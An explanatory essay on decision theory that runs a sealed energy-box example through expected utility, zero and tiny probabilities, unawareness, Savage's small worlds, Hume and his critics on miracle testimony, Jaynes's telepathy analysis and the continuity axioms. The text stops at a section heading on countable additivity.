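# Decision theory and the unexpected: acting on evidence that falls outside known physics

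## What expected-utility reasoning assumes about the possible states of the world

Decision theory is the study of how a person, a firm or a government should choose when the result of a choice depends on facts the chooser does not know. Its standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) credits the main theorems behind the rule to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and to Leonard Savage in 1954, and notes that Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in 1926.

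Anyone who applies the expected-utility rule must start with a list of the ways the world might be. The list usually gets little attention, but it matters when the truth is missing from it, or when the chooser gave the truth such a low probability that hardly any evidence could make it credible. Either can happen when an observation breaks a regularity that everyone took for granted, such as the conservation of energy. Philosophers have argued about what to believe in such cases since Hume's essay on miracles, and economists were still proposing new ways to make decisions in them in November 2026.

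### States, acts and consequences

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954), which defines a state of the world as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". The state space is the list of all the states, and an event is any set of states. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person acting, and an act assigns one consequence to each state.

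Savage's own illustration is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still whole, that may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, and five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, and one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

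The cook might not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Savage split each column in two to cover this, which gives four states, and he thought the same method would work for any such ignorance. The method turns doubt about what an act leads to into doubt about which state is the true one. Defining a state therefore takes a lot of knowledge. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini point out in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (1998) that a state is complete only if the agent knows exactly what every available action would bring about in it.

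With the table in place, the expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ u(f(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ),

where f(sᵢ) is the consequence of the act in state sᵢ, u measures how much the person values that consequence, and P is the person's probability for the state. Both sets of numbers come from preferences. Suppose someone likes Cardiff better than Bangkok and Bangkok better than Amsterdam, and would as soon have Bangkok for certain as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale that runs from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok then has a utility of 0.75. Bets reveal probabilities in a similar way: a person who would rather stake a prize on rain than on a dry day thinks rain the more probable. Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates, exactly one probability function fits them, together with a utility scale whose zero and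 unit are arbitrary.

The preferences in that proof range over every possible assignment of consequences to states, so the proof needs a list of states from the start. Savage derived the probabilities, but not the list, from the person's choices. Replacing expected utility with one of its better-known rivals does not remove the need for a list. *Do You Know What I Mean* (2025) observes that prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed as a generalisation of the standard model, keeps the same commonly known state space, and so do the models of ambiguity, in which a chooser need not settle on a single probability for each state.

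### A sealed box for $100

Suppose a stranger offers a sealed box for $100 and says it gives out more energy than it takes in. The box is worth $1,000,000 to the buyer if the stranger is right and nothing otherwise.

| Act | The box is real | The box is a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | +$999,900 | −$100 |
| Walk away | $0 | $0 |

If p is the probability that the box is real, buying has an expected value of 999,900p − 100(1 − p), or 1,000,000p − 100. This is positive only when p is above 1 in 10,000.

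The calculation treats dollars as if they were utilities. Savage, following Daniel Bernoulli, defended this for gambles that cannot greatly change a person's wealth, but a million dollars would greatly change most people's. For a buyer with $50,000 whose utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, the threshold rises to roughly 1 in 1,500. For a large company, it would be much closer to the simple figure of 1 in 10,000, which is accurate enough for what follows.

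A buyer who knows some physics will start far below that. Say she begins at one in a billion. Her chance of the million is then worth a tenth of a cent, and she keeps her $100. What would change her mind? Bayes's rule sets the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E equal to P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E). Writing the same equation for the rival hypothesis, not-H, and dividing one by the other makes P(E) cancel, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

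P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)].

New odds equal old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. The buyer's odds start at about 1 to 1 billion and have to reach about 1 to 10,000, so she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000.

This is harder to get than it may sound. Suppose the stranger runs a lamp off the box for a week. A real box would certainly manage that, but so would a fake with a decent battery. If one fake in ten could do it, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the buyer's probability rises only to one in 100 million. A single demonstration would take her over the threshold only if no more than one fake in 100,000 could pass it. But because the gap is finite, enough good evidence will get her there.

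### Why a probability of zero never moves

Now suppose the buyer is certain that the box is a fake. Her odds that it is genuine are 0 to 1, and zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, so her probability would not change even if she watched the box light a city for a decade. On a logarithmic scale, the billion-to-one buyer has five powers of ten to climb, while a probability of zero is at minus infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that no finite amount of evidence can cross an infinite distance.

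The British statistician Dennis Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, thought it unreasonable to disregard all evidence in this way. He proposed an extra axiom that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should be given probability zero. He called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. The rule makes an exception for what logic settles, so someone who has computed the millionth digit of π may give probability zero to the other nine possible digits.

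Even a model that looks modest can assign zero probability to some possibilities, and these zeros are easy to overlook. Lindley imagined a scientist who watches a long string of ones and zeros and is sure that each digit is an independent toss of a fair coin. After 100 zeros in a row, this scientist still gives a one-half chance to a 1 in the next place. A colleague who leaves the bias of the coin open learns from the 100 zeros. But after watching 0 and 1 alternate, however many times, the colleague also gives a one-half chance to a 1, since half the digits were ones. A model in which each digit depends on the one before it can capture the alternation but not 011011011. That pattern requires a model in which each digit depends on the previous two, and more complex patterns require still longer dependence. At each stage the scientist has implicitly given zero weight to every pattern that only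 the next model can express. Lindley advised working with a simple model at a probability near one and being ready to abandon it when the data look strange.

Assigning an event probability zero also affects how a person acts. In Savage's theory such an event is null, meaning that what an act would yield if the event occurred has no bearing on the person's choice. If the stranger raised the value of a working box from a million dollars to a trillion, the buyer who is certain it doesn't work would have no more reason to pay, but the one-in-a-billion buyer would. Her chance would then be worth $1,000, so if she still counts dollars as utilities, she should hand over the $100 without a demonstration, a conclusion many people find worse than the certain buyer's stubbornness.

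### Four things called continuity

A working box would break with all past experience. Whether expected-utility reasoning fails there because it assumes continuity depends on which of at least four meanings of "continuity" is intended.

Expected-utility reasoning does not require continuity in the ordinary sense, that the world changes gradually. Savage remarked that his theory makes no formal reference to time. One of his examples of an object of uncertainty is the temperature at noon in Chicago on every day from the year 1 to the year 4000. A state of that world is a whole sequence of temperatures, and a sequence that jumps two hundred degrees overnight is as good a state as any other. Another of his examples is the entire history of the universe. Suppose the stranger says that the box has been dead for years and will start working at noon tomorrow. The buyer adds the state "dead until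 noon, then working", gives it a probability, and multiplies by a million dollars. If the box is worth as much as before once it starts, her threshold is still 1 in 10,000. A year of watching the box do nothing may well lower the probability she gives this state, but as long as the state is on her list with a positive probability, the suddenness of the change makes no difference to the calculation.

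Decision theorists more often mean the Archimedean axiom, a condition on preferences that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem needs. Under this axiom, no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, and so accept a minute chance that a car kills them. Without the axiom, as the economist Peter Hammond notes in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026), a person could rank options lexicographically, always preferring the one with the lower chance of disaster and using money only to break ties. For the box, the axiom guarantees that there is some threshold above zero, though it could be absurdly low.

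Monotone continuity is also a condition on preferences, and it concerns events that shrink to nothing. One example is the event that the box comes to life eventually, but only after day n. As n grows, every state in the event eventually drops out. A box that starts on day 50, for instance, is excluded once n reaches 50. If a buyer strictly prefers buying to walking away, monotone continuity requires that, for large enough n, she still prefer to buy when the deal is changed so that she is ruined if the box first starts after day n. Savage's seven postulates do not guarantee this, because they yield a probability that is only finitely additive. A person could satisfy all seven and still give every one of these events a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Like the Archimedean axiom, this condition bears on how remote dangers and prizes should count once they are on the list.

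The remaining sense, the assumption that the list of states stays the same while the person learns, is the one that causes difficulty. Bayes's rule redistributes probability among states already on the list. Lindley described the ideal case as a scientist whose world includes everything, known and unknown, and who would therefore "never need to rethink" but only calculate after each observation. He added that this is rarely practicable. Hammond goes further and lets the state space grow in ways that nobody, even an outside analyst, can model beforehand. When the list grows, conditioning on what one has seen does not determine the probability of a new state, because that state had no probability before the change.

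### Zero, tiny and never conceived

Three people decline the box. Anna has considered whether it might produce energy from nothing and is certain it does not. Boris puts the chance at one in a billion. Clara saw the box in a shop window, with a price tag and no stranger to explain it, and wondered only whether it held a battery, a spring or nothing. A model based only on their choices could give all three the same state space.

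Dekel and colleagues suggest distinguishing Clara from Anna by telling each of them, "The box might make energy from nothing, or it might not." The sentence carries no information in the usual sense, since it is true whatever the box does. It cannot affect Anna or Boris, but it can change what Clara does. They support the distinction with an argument about contracts. One attraction of a short contract is that the near future is easier to foresee than the distant one. If the parties had merely assigned probability zero to all distant surprises, they would see no harm in leaving them out of a long contract, and would not have this reason to prefer a short one. Since the reason seems real, being unaware of a possibility must differ from assigning it probability zero.

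Clara has not given the missing possibility a very small probability either. The economic model in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) contains an agent who learns by trying actions and whose set of causal theories is too narrow. She could move a little probability onto the missing theories if she knew which they were, but she does not. Cromwell's rule, which is to give no possibility a probability of zero, is limited for the same reason. Anna can follow it by replacing her zero with one in a billion. Clara already follows it for every possibility she has thought of, and the rule would not help her identify the one she is missing.

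*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, defines unawareness broadly. A person is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. She can therefore be unaware of a possibility because she is absent-minded or because she lacks a concept. Their main example is a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She lists two states, in which the moth eats the cactus or does not, and overlooks the possibility that it will eat native plants and become a pest itself. They also mention the people who built Iceland's first hydropower plant in 1904 without considering its effect on the climate. The most extreme cases are hypotheses that, in John Stuart Mill's phrase, "our minds are unfitted to conceive", from a passage Manski quotes in *Coping with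 Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026).

The harm to a decision can be large whichever kind of gap it is. Dominitz and Manski (2026) write in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that the classical theory treats every state on the list as possible and every other state as impossible, without explaining how the chooser drew the line. They warn that too short a list makes some actions look dominated when they are not. An action is dominated if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Suppose, for example, that Clara's box is worth less than $100 whether it holds a battery, a spring or nothing. Buying it then loses money in every state she has listed, and no probabilities for those states would make it worth considering. The obvious repair is to add a state for "none of the above", but somebody then has to say what buying would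 be worth in that state.

### Small worlds

Savage knew that nobody reasons about the whole universe. A chooser works with what he called a small world, formed from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states, which merges states without leaving any out. Suppose one of a dozen eggs is brown. If only the brown egg matters, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. In the world of the dozen, it is a set of 2¹¹, or 2,048, states, one for each possible combination of good and rotten eggs among the other eleven. Merging cannot exclude the true state, because every original state is inside one of the merged states. Savage did allow in passing that a person might also drop states as "virtually impossible", and states with an energy-producing box would be among the first dropped.

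Even merging has a drawback. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who can spend some money on an umbrella, save it, or invest it in Haiti, where there may be a revolution.

| Act | Wet, Haiti calm | Wet, Haiti in revolt | Dry, Haiti calm | Dry, Haiti in revolt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an umbrella | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Save the money | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Invest in Haiti | 10 | −100 | 10 | −100 |

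Someone who thinks only about the weather merges the four columns into two. The umbrella and the savings still have definite values, because a revolution makes no difference to them, but the investment has no definite value in either merged column. One proposal is that such a person tacitly assumes the normal case, no revolution, and enters 10 in both. Investing then has a higher value than every other option. But if the probability of a revolution is just 5 percent, the expected value of investing is 4.5, which is less than the umbrella's value in any weather.

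Savage allowed the consequences in a small world to be uncertain themselves. How much a man enjoys a new convertible, for example, depends on whether he gets his vacation and whether his family stays healthy. This is more realistic, but Savage found that it can distort the probabilities inferred from a person's bets. Suppose a man thinks there is an even chance that the energy box is real, and that a share in an oil company will be worth $100 if the box is a fake and $1 if it is real. An offer of one share if the box is real is then worth 50 cents to him, the same as a lottery ticket with a 1 in 101 chance of an oil share. An observer who treats the share as a fixed prize will conclude that he puts the probability of a real box at 1 in 101 instead of one half. His bets are consistent with one another, so they don't reveal the error. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by such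 a case, but admitted that he had no test for it that avoided "taking the grand world much too seriously".

Savage summed up the choice between large and small worlds with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means surveying every state and every policy now and deciding once for a whole lifetime. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means taking up problems as they arrive. He called the first "utterly ridiculous" if carried to its extreme. Nobody can plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that 50 independent yes-or-no propositions already generate more than 10¹⁵ possible worlds, each of which needs its own probability and utility. Savage's compromise was to take up problems as they arrive, using a world small enough to survey fully before deciding.

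In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) complains that modern Bayesians ignore this restriction and treat Savage's theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. The complaint is fair, but Savage's reason for the restriction was narrow. He said the extreme principle was ridiculous because of the labour involved, not because things might turn out differently than anticipated. He also held that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. His explanation fits picnics and especially chess, where the rules fix every possible position and the player lacks only the time to go through them.

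Clara's difficulty with the box is different, and more time at the shop window might not resolve it. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as large if it contains some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them, and this definition covers her case. Savage admitted that he could state no criteria for choosing a small world in the first place, and left the choice to judgment and experience.

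## Hume, Price, Babbage and Jaynes on evidence against a law of nature, 1748 to 2003

Someone who has put "the box is real" on her list still has to decide how much a stranger's word or a demonstration should change her belief. The Scottish philosopher David Hume addressed this question in his 1748 essay "Of Miracles". He was criticizing religion, and his main examples were resurrections, but he defined a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature", which also covers a box that makes energy from nothing.

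### Hume's maxim

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* that a report of a miracle sets one body of experience against another. People have always seen the law of nature in question hold, but they have also found that witnesses usually tell the truth, though some lie or make mistakes. He concluded that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless its falsehood "would be more miraculous" than the event itself. If a man claimed to have seen a dead person restored to life, Hume would ask whether the event was more probable than a lie or a mistake, and would "always reject the greater miracle".

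To put this in probabilities, let M stand for the miracle and t for the testimony. The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure*, takes the maxim to mean that a person should believe the report only if P(M | t) is greater than P(not-M | t). By the odds form of Bayes's rule, this is the same condition as

P(t | M) / P(t | not-M) > P(not-M) / P(M).

To justify belief, the likelihood ratio of the testimony must be larger than the prior odds against the event. A buyer who starts at one in a billion should therefore believe the stranger only if his story is about a billion times more probable when the box is real than when it is not. Hume was writing about belief, however, and the standard for action can be much lower. The buyer was willing to pay $100 if the probability that the box was real was at least 1 in 10,000, and a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 would raise it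 that far. She could then buy the box without violating Hume's standard, even though she was almost sure it was a fake.

Earman thinks the maxim is a tautology, because it amounts to the claim that testimony cannot make a miracle credible unless it makes the miracle more probable than not. George Campbell, who answered Hume in 1762, had already called it a most certain truth and "the least significant" that anyone had announced so solemnly.

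Earman's more serious objection is to Hume's claim that uniform experience amounts to a "full proof". Hume defined proofs as arguments that leave no room for doubt. Taken literally, the claim gives the law a probability of one and any exception a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise. Earman's counterexample is proton decay. Physicists have watched an enormous number of protons without seeing one decay, but they still pay for detectors that might catch it happening. That would be a waste of money if they gave proton decay a probability of zero.

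Hume's example of an Indian prince runs into the same difficulty. The prince had never experienced cold weather and refused to believe in ice. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", and explained in a later footnote that people who have only seen water in a hot country have no experience of what it does in a Russian winter. Earman replies that every inference from experience extends to conditions nobody has yet observed. If our species arose in the heat of Africa, everyone alive at one time had what Hume called a full proof against the existence of ice.

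Even so, there is a good deal to say for Hume. *Hume's Beautiful Argument* (Internet Infidels, 2019) praises his argument for its simplicity and power. He also did not hold to a probability of zero for violations of natural law. Suppose, he wrote, that writers in every language agreed that total darkness covered the earth for eight days from 1 January 1600, and that travellers kept returning from abroad with the same account. Philosophers should then accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. In a letter of 1761 he also allowed that proofs come in degrees and that a stronger one overcomes a weaker one. Earman replies that this concession removes Hume's difference in kind between miracles and merely marvellous events. That seems right, but Hume's maxim does not depend on the difference.

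Hume's maxim is more useful than Earman and Campbell claim. People often reason from "this witness is right nine times in ten" to "there is a nine in ten chance that it happened", which ignores how unlikely the event was to begin with. Richard Price, the most mathematical of Hume's early critics, made this mistake.

### Price's lottery and Laplace's urn

Richard Price, a minister and pioneer of actuarial science, arranged the posthumous publication in 1763 of the Thomas Bayes essay that gave Bayesian reasoning its name. In 1767 he drew on it for a reply to Hume, which Earman reprints. Price objected that people routinely and rightly accept weak testimony to very improbable events. He imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and carries nine uncommon stories, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected all nine because such events are rarer than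 false reports would be treating a newspaper that is right six times in nine as if it were always wrong.

Price's more extreme case was a lottery with 50,000 tickets. The odds against the tickets being drawn in any particular order are 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 50,000 to one, a number with more than 200,000 digits. A false report is far less improbable than that, yet everyone accepts even the most ordinary report of the draw. Hume wrote to Price that this view of the controversy was "new and plausible and ingenious, and perhaps solid".

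The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked through similar cases in an 1814 essay that Earman also reprints. In these cases, a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten reports on a single draw from an urn that holds a thousand numbers or a thousand balls.

| Report | Its probability if true | Its probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the event after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
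| "Number 79", from a witness who lies at random | 0.9 | 0.1 ÷ 999 | 8,991 | 90% |
| "Number 79", from a witness who picks 79 in one lie out of nine | 0.9 | 0.1 ÷ 9 | 81 | 7.5% |
| "The white ball", when the other 999 are black | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9% |

The odds before the report are 1 to 999 in every row. A witness who lies about the number has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and will hardly ever choose 79, so the announcement of 79 is strong evidence. The evidence gets stronger as numbers are added to the urn, and with a million numbers the probability that 79 was drawn is still 90 percent. A bet on 79 gives the witness a reason to choose it, which removes most of that strength. With the balls, a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 9 however many black balls there are, while the odds against the white one keep growing.

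Price overlooked this. He claimed that if an honest witness errs one time in ten, the odds are nine to one that any report he makes is true. One of his examples was a black ball drawn in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. If the witness mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten and reports black, the probability that the ball is black is only 1 in 12. Price did see that motives matter. He remarked that people readily believe that ticket 1500 came out first in a lottery but hesitate over ticket 1, because a surprising story gives the teller a reason to invent it.

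The stranger's claim about the box is much more like the white ball than the lottery, because a man selling a fake has only one story worth telling, and he would tell the same one if the box were real. The newspaper's record of two in three does not support his claim either, because it comes from reports of triplets and lightning, and nobody has a comparable record for reports of energy from nothing.

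*The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013) describes Price's basic point as being that Hume underestimated the effect of several independent witnesses. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later put the idea into a formula. If each witness's report has a likelihood ratio of r, and the witnesses are independent, then n reports have a combined ratio of rⁿ. At a ratio of 10 each, nine witnesses raise odds of one in a billion to even. At a ratio of 1.1, it takes 218. As Earman points out, the witnesses can be quite unreliable, provided that each is somewhat more likely to report the event if it happened than if it did not.

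Independence is much harder to achieve. It means that, given the truth about the box, one witness's report does not make another's more probable. A thousand spectators at the same conjuring show are not independent, because the trick that fools one fools the rest. Earman says that even hundreds of millions of reports of alien abduction would not persuade him. Many of these people have watched the same television programmes, and he suspects that collective hysteria leaves them unable to report accurately. He admits that this puts him close to Hume, but he regards it as a personal opinion that only difficult research into particular cases could support.

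### The next sunrise

Hume appealed to uniform experience without working out how much confidence a given amount of it should produce. Bayes's essay supplied a way to do so. Suppose that each trial succeeds with the same unknown chance p, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally probable. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is

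∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is Laplace's rule of succession.

The same answer can be derived without calculus. A marker and then n balls land at random on a line, and a ball counts as a success if it lands to the left of the marker. The chance of success depends only on where the marker fell, which could be anywhere. The marker and the balls divide the line into n + 2 gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. If s balls are to the left of the marker, so are s + 1 of the gaps.

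Price applied Bayes's method to a person newly arrived in the world who watches the sun set and then sees it return. He calculated that one return gives odds of 3 to 1 that the chance of another is greater than 1/2. The rule of succession puts the probability of another return at 2/3. After a million returns, or about 2,700 years, that probability rises to 1,000,001/1,000,002.

An unbroken run is another matter. To find the probability of r more sunrises in a row after n without a failure, multiply the successive probabilities:

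(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + r)/(n + r + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + r + 1).

After a million sunrises, the probability of a second unbroken million is about one half. For any number n of past sunrises, the probability of r more without a break falls to zero as r grows without limit. Price accepted this conclusion. He wrote that experience gives us no reason at all to believe that an event "will always happen", and he thought this left plenty of room for miracles. Earman notes with some amusement that it leaves too much room, because these assumptions make an eventual exception to every such law certain.

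So Hume's rule gives zero probability to the exception, and the rule of succession gives zero to the law, because it spreads the prior probability evenly over p and leaves none for the single value p = 1. Earman's remedy is to reserve some prior probability for that value. Suppose the newcomer gives a 1 in 1,000 chance to "the sun always returns" and spreads the rest evenly. After a million sunrises, her probability for the law is about 99.9 percent, and her probability that the sun fails tomorrow is about one in a billion. The rule of succession puts the chance of failure at about one in a million, and most of the difference comes from the 1 in 1,000 she reserved beforehand.

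### Babbage's engine

The rule of succession also assumes that the chance of success is the same at every trial. In *The ninth Bridgewater treatise*, published in 1837, Babbage described a machine that violates this assumption. He asked the reader to imagine watching the numbers on the wheels of a calculating engine, a mechanical computer he had devised. As The Spectator reported in its review that June, the numbers start at 1 and go up by one at a time until they reach 100,000,001. The next number is 100,010,002. The engine's maker had set it at the start to follow one rule for that many terms and then another, so the change happens without a fault or anyone touching the engine.

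*Babbage's Calculating Engines* reprints a chapter in which Babbage asks how long a spectator would have to count before being sure of the rule. He guesses that a hundred terms would satisfy some people. By the rule of succession, someone who has seen 100 million terms follow it should give odds of about 100 million to one that the next will too.

The hypotheses "it adds one for ever" and "it adds one up to 100,000,001 and then changes" both give a probability of one to everything the spectator sees before the change. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 at every step, and 100 million terms leave their relative odds unchanged. The long run does eliminate the rules that would have changed earlier. Confidence that the counting will go on has to come from something besides the count, such as a prior opinion that engines seldom change their rule, or a look at the gears. One appearance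 of 100,010,002 refutes "it adds one for ever", and a spectator who had given even a small probability to rules with a change in them can learn from it at once.

In a later chapter, *Argument from Laws intermitting*, Babbage imagines an engine that prints square numbers for thousands of years, then a single cube, then squares until it wears out. If the maker arranged this at the beginning, the cube follows from the mechanism as necessarily as any of the squares, and the law that the spectator inferred was only part of the real one. Babbage thought that miracles might be like this, but the point holds without the theology. If a box did make energy from nothing, physicists would look for a wider law that agrees with the conservation of energy wherever conservation had already been tested.

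Babbage compared exceptions to a law of nature to isolated points on a curve. The equation y² = x²(x − 1) is a simpler example than his. Its graph is a smooth curve starting at x = 1, plus a single point at (0, 0). That point looks like a mistake, but it satisfies the equation just as the points on the curve do. Babbage called this an "apparent discontinuity".

Someone who knows the equation can also find the dot in advance. The mathematician William Hamilton worked out from the wave theory of light that a single ray travelling in one special direction inside certain crystals should come out as a cone. Humphrey Lloyd, who tested this prediction, called it "opposed to all the analogies derived from experience". Someone extrapolating from ordinary refraction would have given the cone almost no chance. Lloyd found it, though it was twice as wide as Hamilton had calculated until Lloyd narrowed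 the opening for the light.

### Mrs Stewart's guesses

By the 1950s, supporters of telepathy had striking experimental results but no theory that predicted it. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes discussed one set of these results in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, published in 2003, five years after his death. His section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* concerns an experiment, reported in a 1954 book, in which Gloria Stewart guessed cards. By chance she should have been right one time in five, or 7,420 times in 37,100 guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She was right 9,410 times, or 25.4 percent, which is 25.8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance.

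Let f be her success rate and p the rate expected from chance. The likelihood ratio between "her true rate is f" and "she is guessing" is

exp{n [f ln(f/p) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − p))]},

which comes to about 10¹³⁶. Jaynes put his own prior odds for extrasensory perception at one to ten billion. He reached this figure with a method that *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012) credits to the statistician I. J. Good, in which a person uses probability theory backwards to measure the strength of a belief. With only chance and telepathy to choose between, the data therefore satisfy Hume's condition with 126 powers of ten to spare.

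Jaynes still did not believe it. The calculation leaves out every other way in which such a report could come about. Somebody might have kept the records badly, or left out the days when Mrs Stewart did poorly. She might have used a little mirror that the researchers failed to notice, or the whole experiment might have been a fake. Jaynes called all of these "deception", deliberate or not, and reckoned that one could think of perhaps a hundred. Suppose that they predict her score about as well as telepathy does. Chance predicts it so badly that it drops out, and what remains is

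P(telepathy | data) ≈ P(telepathy) / [P(telepathy) + P(deception)],

with the prior probabilities on the right. Jaynes thought each kind of deception more probable than telepathy to begin with, so he went on thinking so. A more spectacular score would only have made him surer of deception.

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a factory example from *Multiple hypothesis testing*, an earlier section of the book. An inspector has a large box of parts and believes, at odds of ten to one, that a sixth of them are defective rather than a third. She also gives one chance in a million to a disaster in which 99 in 100 are defective. She tests the parts one at a time, and every one is bad. Each bad part is about three times as probable under the disaster hypothesis as under the hypothesis that a third are defective, and after the eleventh the disaster becomes the most probable hypothesis, at roughly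 63 percent. For most ordinary results she could have ignored it. But if she had left it off her list, these results would have made her almost certain that a third of the parts were bad. In the same way, a reader who lists only chance and telepathy has to conclude that Mrs Stewart was telepathic.

### A test that a fraud would fail

The buyer of the sealed box should now distinguish two kinds of fake. Most fakes are duds that would fail any decent demonstration, but a few might pass every demonstration the stranger offers. Suppose she gives the second kind a probability of 1 in 100 and keeps the probability of new physics at 1 in a billion.

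| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability that it passes | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | about 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Good fraud | 0.01 | 1 | 0.9999999 |
| New physics | 0.000000001 | 1 | 0.0000001 |

The demonstration has raised the probability of new physics a hundredfold, to one in ten million. Repeating it cannot raise that probability further, because more successes are equally probable under fraud and under new physics, so the odds stay at ten million to one in favor of fraud. She would need a probability a thousand times higher to buy. She may have given the lamp's first week a likelihood ratio of 10, but she would be wrong to multiply by 10 again for every further week, because a fake good enough to last the first week is more likely to last the following ones.

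Only a test that a fraud would probably fail can take her further. Jaynes had himself been suspected of fraud. He and G. L. Bretthorst had found a way of analysing signals from magnetic resonance experiments that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought people would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50 percent improvement, but their colleagues found it more probable that the two were charlatans. They won the doubters over by giving away the computer programs, so that anyone could try the method on data they chose themselves. Jaynes also recalled that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stones falling from the sky as folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine.

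The buyer might have a laboratory of her choice open the box, weigh it, and run it for much longer than any battery or fuel of that weight could last. Suppose that only one good fraud in 10,000 would pass, perhaps because the stranger had bribed the staff. Before the test, the probability of a fraud that would pass was one in a million, and the probability of new physics was one in a billion. If the box passes, the probability of new physics is therefore about 1 in 1,000. More tests by the same staff would add little, since a bribe that worked once would probably work again. She should still think the box is almost certainly a fraud, but she should also pay the $100, because 1 in 1,000 is ten times her threshold.

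## The continuity axioms of 1944 to 1971 and the later dispute over rare catastrophes

So far the buyer has had only $100 to lose. Suppose the stranger admits that a faulty box can explode and kill its owner. People accept small risks of death all the time, as with the dropped $10 bill, but many also feel that no sum of money could justify risking their lives. Someone who always acted on that feeling would violate two continuity axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the first in 1944, and the second was added to the theory twenty years later.

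### A small enough chance of death

Let A be owning a working box, B keeping the $100, and C dying in an explosion. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C. Write [A, p, C] for a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. The Archimedean axiom requires that there be two probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

[A, p, C] is better than B, and B is better than [A, q, C].

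The first half of the axiom implies that the buyer would accept some risk of death to get the box, and the second half implies that she would refuse some risk short of certain death. If she maximizes expected utility, some probability makes her indifferent between B and the lottery. Stefánsson states the axiom in this form in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*.

Suppose her utilities are 0 for C, 0.9999 for B and 1 for A. The lottery then has an expected utility of p, so she should take it if p is above 0.9999, which means a risk of death below 1 in 10,000. If the prize improved her life by only a hundredth as much, the limit would be about 1 in a million.

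Suppose the buyer drops the axiom and ranks lotteries over A, B and C lexicographically, first by the risk of death and then by the chance of getting the box. She can rank any two lotteries, and her rankings never form a cycle. She also satisfies independence, another axiom of expected utility, under which an outcome with the same probability in both lotteries doesn't affect how they are ranked. Yet no formula can assign each lottery a single number so that better lotteries always have higher numbers.

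To see why, suppose there were such a formula, U. Given two lotteries with the same risk of death, below 1, she prefers the one that otherwise gives her the box to the one that otherwise lets her keep the $100. U therefore gives the first a higher number, and some fraction lies in the gap between the two numbers. The gaps for two different risks cannot overlap, because she ranks every lottery with the lower risk above every lottery with the higher one. Each risk between 0 and 1 would therefore have a different fraction. But Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so U cannot exist.

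Two numbers for each lottery, the risk of death and the chance of the box, would describe her preferences, provided we always compare the risks first. She would hardly ever use the second number, because two real options almost never carry exactly the same risk of death.

### From finite to countable additivity

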